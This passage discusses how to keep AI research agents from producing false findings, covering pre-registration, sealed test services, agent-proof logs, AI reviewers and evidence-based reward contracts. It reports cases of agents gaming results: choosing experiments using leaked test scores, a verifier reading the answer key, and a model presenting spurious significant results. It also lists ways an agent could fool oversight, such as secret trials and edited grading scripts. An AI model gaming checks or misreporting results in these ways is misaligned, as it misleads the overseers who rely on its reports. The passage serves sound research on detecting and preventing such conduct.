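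### What to register

Pre-registration means making a dated, unalterable record of the hypothesis, design and analysis before anyone sees the data. The US trial register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and holds over half a million entries. Psychologists took up the practice more slowly, amid growing doubts about published findings. When a 2015 project repeated a set of studies, only 36% of the repeats found significant results, compared with 97% of the originals. Vaccaro argues that researchers should also pre-register experiments on AI models, and provides a template. The table adapts this template to the comparison of two training recipes.

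| What to fix | In the recipe comparison | What an agent could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | The exact starting model, and the version of any model that grades answers | Switch to a grader that favours the new recipe |
| Prompts and settings | The full text of the test prompts, the randomness setting, the length limit and the number of retries | Reword the prompts until a gain appears |
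| Tools | The training code and the grading script | Fix a bug only when the result is disappointing |
| Exclusions | The treatment of refusals, unreadable answers and crashed runs | Drop the new recipe's failures |
| Analysis | The main measure, the test and the threshold | Report whichever measure improved |

The record has to include the exact model version because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. If the agent makes any judgement during the final test, such as whether an odd answer counts as correct, the record also has to include the agent's own version, prompt and tools. It's simpler to have a fixed program run the final test.

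Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. Trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, but readers should know that the researcher may have chosen the registered prompt because it gave the expected answer. The plan can leave decisions open if it includes a rule for each one, such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because cost no longer limits how many a researcher can try. Meta-analyses, which pool published studies, are also nearly free to redo, and researchers now widely register them. Publishing the code can't replace registration, because it lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't show which analyses came before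 it.

A trial on people has no data when it is registered, but anyone can query a released model at any time. A researcher or an agent can therefore run the whole experiment in secret, keep the version that works and then register it. Vaccaro's template requires a statement that data collection hasn't begun, and relies on the risk to a researcher's reputation to deter false statements. An agent has no comparable reputation to lose and may have no memory of what it tried in earlier sessions. Its statement is therefore weak evidence unless a log confirms it.

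### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to rule out secret trials. The researcher develops the procedure on current models and registers it, along with a precise description of which future models qualify. The researcher then runs the procedure on the first qualifying model released, which nobody outside its maker could have queried beforehand.

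They tested this on two questions with known answers. In the first, a model judged whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. Public chatbots didn't exist yet, so the correct share of AI reviews is zero. In the second, a model compared 100 pairs of consecutive daily food logs and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day actually had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

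The researchers tried 11 versions of the prompt and settings, some of them slanted, on 20 models from four companies. They counted a version as a successful hack if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time. Hacks that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the food logs.

They also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

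The 73% is hard to interpret without knowing how often any version would succeed. In the food-log task, a fair coin would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, and 24% of the usable results (44 of 184) counted as hacks. A version that had just worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, hardly more often than an average version. Searching the old models therefore gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage, which is good evidence for the proposal. But many of these hacks were probably luck. An ordinary one-sided test would require 59%, which only two of the 184 results reached, and neither version reached it again on the next model.

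Searching helped more in the review task, where hacks carried over to the next model 26% of the time, while only 12% of all results counted as hacks. A few ways of slanting a prompt evidently work on several models.

Someone registering on a random day in the period studied would have waited a median of only about 10 days for a new model. Waiting for a newer model without registering would offer little protection, because four of the six models that came out after the registration had at least one version that worked as a hack. The protocol also found real effects about as often as repeating the measurement on the same model did.

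The method still has two loopholes. First, a researcher could secretly register many versions of a plan and report only the one that works. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that another, OSF, eventually makes every registration public. But an agent can write ten different-looking plans in minutes, so a team would also need to limit how many the agent may file. Second, a company can test its own model long before release, so the method offers no protection against the company's own researchers and agents.

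A failure on the next model is also ambiguous if the hypothesis was about how a particular model behaves, since the effect may have been real in the old model and absent from the new one. The recipe comparison avoids both this ambiguity and the wait, because a team can get unseen data for the final test by training new models after registration and testing them on items the agent has never had access to.

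### A service that holds the outcomes

In a trial, a monitoring committee sees results that are hidden from the investigators. For an agent, a separate service can hold the test items and answers in an account the agent can't read. The agent submits its registered analysis, and the service checks that the files haven't changed, runs the analysis and publishes the result. The service runs the analysis only once, because the agent would learn more about the sealed items from each further result.

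Luo and colleagues tested what happens without this separation. They took five experiments from a research project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score, and asked each automated research system which experiment to pursue.

| Choice over 200 trials | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
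|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 picks the best experiment | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 picks the worst experiment | 0% | 49% |
| Agent Laboratory picks the best experiment | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory picks the worst experiment | 1% | 10% |

"Best" and "worst" refer to the training and validation scores, which stayed the same, so the shift in choices came from the test scores.

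Programs often crash on new data, and an agent that debugs its analysis on the sealed data will learn about that data. The service can therefore give the agent an artificial data set in the same format to test its program on. If the program still crashes on the sealed data, a person who hasn't seen any results can fix it and record the change.

The service can also run planned interim analyses, applying the registered thresholds and telling the agent only whether to continue or stop. Unlike a committee, it can't weigh an unexpected harm against a benefit, so a person needs the authority to halt the experiment for reasons the plan doesn't cover.

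### Records outside the agent's reach

The software that starts an agent's jobs has to record what the agent tried, and the agent must not have permission to alter that record. The record should include every analysis command and score request, as well as the training runs.

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Of these, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

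Luo and colleagues measured how much these records help a reviewer. They assembled 200 AI-generated projects for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without. Some flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted those by hand. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for the flaw, first with only the paper, then with the logs and code too. Each entry gives the share of flawed projects the model caught, then the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged.

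| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67%, 52% | 87%, 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47%, 56% | 83%, 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42%, 44% | 76%, 29% |
| Results selected after the fact | 32%, 25% | 67%, 27% |
| All four | 47%, 44% | 78%, 30% |

The logs and code more than doubled the auditor's chance of catching selected results, with hardly any more false alarms.

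Even so, most of its warnings would be wrong in a field where selection is uncommon. If 10 of 100 papers reported selected results, the auditor, with logs and code, would flag about 31 papers, and only about 7 of them would have selected results. A person would have to check each flagged paper. The auditor was a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better, but any reviewer has little evidence of selection when a paper leaves out the discarded attempts.

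### Reviewers that run the code

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, reports the largest test of AI agents reviewing one another. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the preprint's methods and results. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote studies, shared code and data, and reviewed each other's work. Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

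The agents were good at checking numbers. They kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported figures to their source files. When they recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

Reviewers that read only the text did much worse. The agents had founded their own journal, and its agent editor commented that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The journal's referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly mentioned the limitation.

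When the referees were unavailable, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

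Running the code also showed which criticisms mattered. A guest editor turned 276 referee comments into programs and ran them on the studies' data. The major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and the minor ones in 24 of 120. A team that accepted every major comment and dismissed every minor one would therefore have rejected 79 conclusions that survived the check and missed 24 that were wrong.

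The agents were less reliable at interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was none. At one point, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on server requests and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

AI models also have difficulty judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and on which the researchers were confident.

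The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With 92 pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 points, so most models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

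The researchers' preferences do not show which project would succeed. When *TASTE* was posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader also objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. But a much larger survey, reported in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), had a similar result. It collected ratings of AI-generated ideas from 6,749 scientists and found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on those ratings did considerably better, so training may partly explain this weakness.

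A team can use AI reviewers to check whether the code follows the registered plan and whether the reported numbers match the code's output. For now, people need to decide whether the question is worth testing and whether the conclusion follows from the result.

### How far the analogy with trials holds

A team can undo what an agent has learned, which is a large advantage over working with human trial staff. In the LIGHT trial of Contrave, the people who had learned the interim result could not forget it. If a team accidentally shows an agent the sealed results, it can delete that copy of the agent and restart from an earlier state. It also has to remove the results from any notes, files and shared messages that the new copy can read.

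The team can also control exactly what each agent sees. In controlled trials within the 936-agent study, agents that saw one another's scores clustered around an early leader and explored less. Blocking information between agents can therefore improve the search as well as protect the final test. A team can also replay an agent on altered data to measure how much the results influence its choices, which would be hard to do with a human analyst who remembers the first attempt.

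The team can test reviewers in a similar way before anyone relies on them, by giving each reviewer drafts with known flaws, along with corrected versions, and counting how many it sorts correctly. This would have exposed the weakness of the text-only referees at once.

The main disadvantage is that AI reviewers may all miss the same flaw. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of serious flaws. If three reviewers make independent mistakes, all three miss only 2.7% of these flaws. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three miss about 15%, and adding more reviewers of the same kind barely reduces that figure. About two thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model family shared blind spots.

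In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) describes MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents that draws each review panel from different model families where possible. Mixing model families should help, but different companies train their models on much of the same text. Torres also summarises an account by Yue Shen, whose team used a separate reviewing agent in a protein-design competition. The reviewer helped but didn't guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

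A second disadvantage is that an agent can't be held responsible. A statistician who leaks interim results may lose their job and reputation, and a company that ignores the regulator may lose its drug approval. An agent has no career or money at stake, so the rules have to bind the people who run it. For example, a named person can sign the registration and take responsibility for the result.

Those people may also control the sealed service, the log and the choice of reviewers. They could run a reviewer repeatedly until it approves the paper. Recording every review in the same log would reveal this if an outside organisation kept it. Without outside control, the arrangement resembles a trial whose sponsor appoints the committee, holds the results and decides what to publish.

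### Trying to refute the finding

In April 2026, Fa and Culjak proposed a falsification-first standard, which would require every claim an agent makes from existing data to come with evidence of a serious attempt to refute it. The agent would look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to expose a false result. Publishers would require an analysis that others can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Such checks once took too much work to require routinely, but agents make them easy.

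Agents probably won't do this without instructions. In Evans's survey, no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, which human scientists did more freely.

A search for refutations can be as selective as a search for discoveries. In Fa and Culjak's own experiment, the agent they told to find no link between vitamin D and depression found none, using defensible methods. If a critic runs ten independent checks on a true finding, and each has a 5% chance of failing, at least one will fail 40% of the time. A check may also miss a real effect because it uses too little data. The critic therefore needs a fixed list of checks, a rule for what counts as failure, and enough data to detect the effect.

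The standard could also discourage exploration, because a promising idea often starts with weak evidence that wouldn't hold up under ten checks designed to refute the idea. Vaccaro answers a similar worry about registration by saying that researchers may explore freely if they label the results as exploratory. The same distinction would limit the number of checks an agent has to run. An agent with 200 ideas would need 2,000 checks to test them all, but only 50 to test the five it wants to present as findings. It could keep the other 195 as leads.

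Even if a claim survives attempts to refute it on existing data, Fa and Culjak would still treat it as a hypothesis until a new experiment confirms it. A flaw in how the data were produced may affect every check.

### A protocol for the recipe comparison

Suppose a team lets an agent search for a better training recipe and wants to know whether the winning recipe really beats the old one. The following protocol combines plans, sealed data and independent review.

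1. Explore. The agent tries whatever it likes on 5,000 development items. The software that starts its jobs logs every training run, score and analysis command outside the agent's reach. After trying 60 variants, the agent nominates one.
2. Try to refute. A critic built on another company's model reads the code and log and runs three checks that the team chose before the search. It confirms that the old recipe had as much computing time as the new one, that neither recipe trained on the development items, and that the grading script gives scrambled answers a low score. If a check fails, the agent returns to the first step.
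3. Register. A named person signs a dated record of both recipes, the starting model, the code, the test prompts, the exclusions and the decision rule. The log supplies the number of variants tried.
4. Train and test. Only now does the sealed service draw eight random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. For each seed, it trains one model with each recipe and gives both the same 1,000 sealed items, using new items for every seed. Before testing, it replaces any item that appears in either recipe's training data.
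5. Decide. The service reports an improvement if the new recipe scores higher in at least seven of the eight pairs. A tie counts against the new recipe. So does a pair in which either training run crashes twice.
6. Publish and review. The service releases the result whatever it is, with the average gain and its confidence interval. A reviewer reruns the analysis from the raw answers, and a person checks that the written conclusion claims no more than the test supports.

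If the recipes are equally good, the new one has at most a one-half chance of winning each pair, and at most a 9/256 (3.5%) chance of winning at least seven of eight. The result needs no correction for the 60 variants, because nothing in the final test influenced the agent's choice among them. The critic's checks don't affect the error rate either, since they come before anyone has used a sealed item.

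The test's power depends on how much the measured gain varies between pairs. If it typically varies by 2.5 points, the protocol detects a true gain of five points about 99% of the time, three points 77% of the time and two points 47% of the time. The average gain over eight pairs would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly plus or minus two points.

This requires 16 training runs. If that is too many, the team can use smaller models, but the result will apply only to models of that size. Training one model per recipe would take even less compute, but the team couldn't tell a better recipe from a lucky run.

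If the new recipe wins six of the eight pairs, the team can't add two more pairs and recount the wins. It can register a second test with new seeds and new items, and count it against the error budget that covers all the agent's claims. The team can move the first 8,000 sealed items into the development set, since anyone can now read the models' answers to them.

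## Rewards that do not pay for false findings

Registration, sealed data and outside review limit what an experimenter can do. A judge can also change the experimenter's rewards so that the experimenter doesn't benefit from a false finding. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem. The principal, such as a drug regulator, decides whether to reward a claim. The agent, here meaning any experimenter, gains from a positive result and knows more about the product than the principal does.

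### When a 5% threshold invites bad trials

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, start from a simple example. A company can pay $10 million for a trial that an effective drug passes 80% of the time and a worthless one 5% of the time. The company knows that its drug is worthless. If approval would bring in $100 million, the trial has an expected profit of

0.05 × $100 million − $10 million = −$5 million,

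so the company stays out. If approval would bring in $1 billion, the expected profit is $40 million, and the company has good reason to run the trial even though it will probably fail.

Suppose there are 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, and every company runs a trial. Of every 21 drugs, the regulator approves on average one worthless drug and 0.8 effective ones, so 56% of approved drugs are worthless. The test has the same false-positive rate as before, but the larger prize has attracted worse candidates. A company testing a worthless drug breaks even on average when the false-positive rate equals the cost divided by the prize, which is 1% here. At a rate of 0.5%, it would expect to lose $5 million.

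Bates and colleagues applied the same calculation to simplified versions of the FDA's approval rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total. The table gives the expected profit from a worthless drug.

| Approval rule | Chance that a worthless drug passes | If approval brings $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two significant trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
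| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| At least one significant trial out of two | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one significant trial and one non-significant one.

The FDA has since moved away from requiring two trials. In February 2026, two of its senior officials announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Former officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Practice had already been changing, and from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one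 (Kaplan, 2026, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*).

A worthless drug has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour in one ordinary trial. Testing it at a cost of $50 million would break even with a prize of $2 billion, compared with $80 billion under the two-trial rule. Requiring confirmatory evidence as well raises the $2 billion figure, and how much depends on how strictly the FDA judges that evidence.

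These calculations leave out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs. Companies also seldom know for certain that a drug is worthless. But Bates and colleagues point out that companies have a nearly endless supply of abandoned drug candidates, and a lax rule could make many of them profitable to test. They also cite a more reassuring 2016 analysis by Aleksey Tetenov, who concluded that even a 15% false-positive rate would deter companies from testing worthless drugs that would earn average profits if approved.

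### Paying in proportion to the evidence

According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a testing procedure is incentive compatible if it discourages participation by experimenters who know the null hypothesis is true. Bates and colleagues achieve this by replacing the fixed prize with a contract.

1. The company chooses a reward rule from a menu that the regulator has published.
2. It pays the cost C of the trial.
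3. The trial produces data, and the rule converts them into an e-value E.
4. The regulator lets the company earn at most C × E from the drug.

If the drug is worthless, E is at most 1 on average. The average reward is therefore at most C, which the company has already spent, so the company can't expect a profit. Conversely, if a reward rule never lets the company expect a profit from a worthless drug, the reward divided by C is an e-value, so every safe contract has this form.

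The $1 billion prize in the first example isn't safe, because it pays 100 times the cost 5% of the time, or five times the cost on average. The regulator could keep the 5% threshold and limit earnings to $200 million, or keep the $1 billion prize and lower the threshold to 1%.

The regulator can offer every possible e-value and let the company choose. If the company can earn at most R from the drug, its best choice is an all-or-nothing test with a false-positive rate of C/R. A company with a $1 billion market would choose a 1% threshold, and one with a $100 million market would choose 10%. In an ordinary one-sided test, the effective drug's chance of passing would fall from 80% to about 56% in the large market and rise to about 89% in the small one. A company with a large market can afford a bigger trial to make up for the lower chance. The regulator doesn't need to know the market's size,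 because the threshold that is most profitable for the company is also the appropriate one.

Bates and colleagues also prove that only these contracts protect a regulator who doesn't know what share of products are worthless. Under any other contract, the harm from worthless products would outweigh the benefit from effective ones if enough products were worthless.

A contract that deters bad products can also deter good ones, because a cautious company may not want to risk the cost of a trial. In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study a company that is unsure whether its product works and a regulator that refunds part of the trial costs if it approves the product. In simulations based on antibiotic development, their sequential procedure raised the benefit to society by more than 35% over standard trials. An e-value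 contract could include such a refund, but would have to count it as part of the reward.

The contract also fails if the company can supply a false number for the calculation. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which a company understates how much its measurements vary. The true effect is zero and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1.5, but the company claims an effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Under one common formula, its average reward from a single measurement is 1.87 times its cost. Every reward rule on the menu must therefore be safe for all possible amounts of variation, whatever the company reports. Ramdas constructs menus that meet this condition and make honest reporting most profitable for a company whose product works.

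### Paying as evidence accumulates

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contract to experiments with no fixed length. The experimenter pays the entry cost C once, places each bet before seeing the next result and may stop at any time. A contract is safe if an experimenter with a worthless product can't expect to receive more than C, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop.

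Under deferred payment, the experimenter receives one payment, when they stop. The contract is safe exactly when the reward divided by C is an e-process, because an e-process is an e-value no matter when the experimenter stops. In the earlier bet on two training recipes, nine wins and one loss turned $1 into $19.22. With an entry cost of C = 100, a developer who stopped there would receive 1,922. Testing one more item would change the reward to 2,883 after a win or 961 after a loss.

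Under incremental payment, the experimenter receives money along the way and never has to return it. For example, a regulator might let a company sell a drug in part of the market based on interim results. Paying the entry cost C times the highest evidence reached so far would be too generous. Suppose C is 100, and the contract pays 100 at once, another 100 when the evidence reaches 2, another 200 at 4 and another 400 at 8. By Ville's inequality, a worthless product has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching evidence a. The payments for such a product could therefore cost the regulator 100 + 50 + 50 + 50 = 250 on average, and each further doubling could add another 50.

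Chugg and colleagues solve this with milestones. The contract promises a payment r the first time the evidence reaches a level a, and it is safe if

sum of (r / a) over all milestones ≤ C.

The following contract has an entry cost of 100 and uses the whole budget.

| Evidence reached | Payment | Highest chance for a worthless product | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
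| 80 | 4,000 | 1.25% | 50 |
| Total | 5,000 | | 100 |

If a worthless product has these highest chances of reaching the milestones, its developer loses 100 in 95% of cases, gains 900 in 3.75% and gains 4,900 in 1.25%, and so breaks even on average. If the product works, a developer who bets sensibly and can afford to continue will eventually reach both milestones and gain 4,900.

The regulator can choose how to divide the budget across milestones. Spending it all on the first would allow a payment of 2,000, and spending it all on the second would allow 8,000. A smoother schedule pays C × (√a − 1), where a is the highest evidence so far. At an evidence level of 100, it would have paid 900, whereas a deferred contract would pay 10,000 to a developer who stopped there. The smoother schedule pays less because it lets developers keep what they have received.

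A developer with a good product still has to choose its bets well. In Chugg and colleagues' simulations of milestone contracts, simple betting rules earned at least 98% of the best possible reward when delay mattered little. But when each round of waiting reduced a payment's value by 10% and most of the budget was reserved for the last milestone, the standard rule for making evidence grow earned only 63%.

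Their contract charges nothing for further rounds, so a developer who is paid incrementally has no reason to stop. That doesn't suit training runs, which use computing time every round. Bates and colleagues describe a contract with a separate cost for each round, but the parties have to fix the maximum number of rounds in advance.

### Persuasion by choice of experiment

An experimenter who reports honestly can still steer whoever judges the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if the evidence makes guilt at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its full result.

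If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, a perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it implicates is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor wins 60% of cases, even though the judge knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

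The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Acquitting everyone would have freed 30 guilty defendants out of 100, and the judge still makes 30 errors by convicting innocent ones instead. A stricter standard would limit the prosecutor's influence. If the judge required a 90% probability of guilt, the best investigation for the prosecutor would produce convictions in only 33% of cases.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't hide or distort the result, and they give registered drug trials as a clear example of this. Registration doesn't remove this kind of influence, because the experimenter still chooses which trial to register.

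Paying by the strength of the evidence would make the prosecutor's investigation less attractive. Its result is 7/3 times as probable for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one, so with an entry cost of 100 it would earn only 233. But the contract pays for evidence against a null hypothesis, and an experimenter who can choose that hypothesis may choose one that is easy to reject. An AI agent could pick a benchmark that suits its recipe, report a real gain there and collect the reward, even if the recipe doesn't help on the tasks the team cares about. To prevent this, the team has to choose the test items and the null hypothesis itself.

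### What carries over to AI agents

The closest application to AI in this literature concerns how to pay a company that provides AI services. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a client who can't see whether a provider is using the expensive model it promised or a cheaper one. Paying for each successful task can fail to deter the provider from using the cheaper model if the client leaves after the first success, because the provider receives one payment either way. In the paper's data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much, so using Sonnet would cut the provider's expected cost of reaching that first success by about 64%. Among contracts that work whenever the client leaves, the one that needs the smallest budget bases payment on a running comparison of how probable the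 observed results are under each model.

A provider has costs to cover and wants to make money, as contract theory assumes. Neither Bates and colleagues nor Chugg and colleagues tried their contracts on an AI research agent, so the conclusions below are inferences from the contracts' assumptions.

An agent may pay nothing to start a test because its team pays for the computing time, so any positive reward makes a useless test worth running. The team could deduct 100 points whenever the agent starts a test and give it zero points if it declines. The agent would then lose another 100 points each time it reworded a failed hypothesis and started again. But if the training method ignores negative scores, the deduction disappears, and a useless test could earn up to 100 points on average under the milestone contract.

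Even when someone does pay, the contract has to be based on the actual cost, which Ramdas assumes is fixed and known. If a contract is based on a cost of 100 but AI agents have reduced it to 10, the developer of a worthless product can expect a profit of up to 90. Cheap experiments also make fixed thresholds easier to exploit. If an analysis costs $10 and a publishable finding is worth $10,000, each useless attempt has an expected profit of $490 under a test at the 5% level.

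The agent's training may also have rewarded behaviour that the contract doesn't. Describing the contract in a prompt doesn't change what the agent learned to do. If human graders preferred reports with striking findings during training, the agent may keep producing them even when the contract makes them unprofitable. GPT-6-Luna led with significant results in nearly all the job-programme data sets where the programme had no effect, although nobody had offered it a reward for this.

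The guarantee also requires real data and a fixed measurement. Bates and colleagues exclude hidden actions that affect the outcome, and Ramdas writes that "strategic data manipulation is arguably impossible to handle". An agent that can edit the grading script or discard failed runs could produce strong evidence for a useless recipe. The milestone contract may even increase the incentive to manipulate data, because it pays another 4,000 when the evidence rises from 20 to 80, whereas an ordinary test pays the same for any result past the threshold. The evidence should therefore come from a sealed service.

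A safe contract removes the expected profit from false findings but doesn't limit how many an agent reports. An agent that wrongly believes in its recipes, or doesn't respond to losses, will keep starting tests, and some useless recipes will reach a milestone by chance, so a team would still need an error budget. To find out whether the contract deters the agent, the team could let it examine recipes known to be useless, offer it the contract for each one, and count how often it declines.
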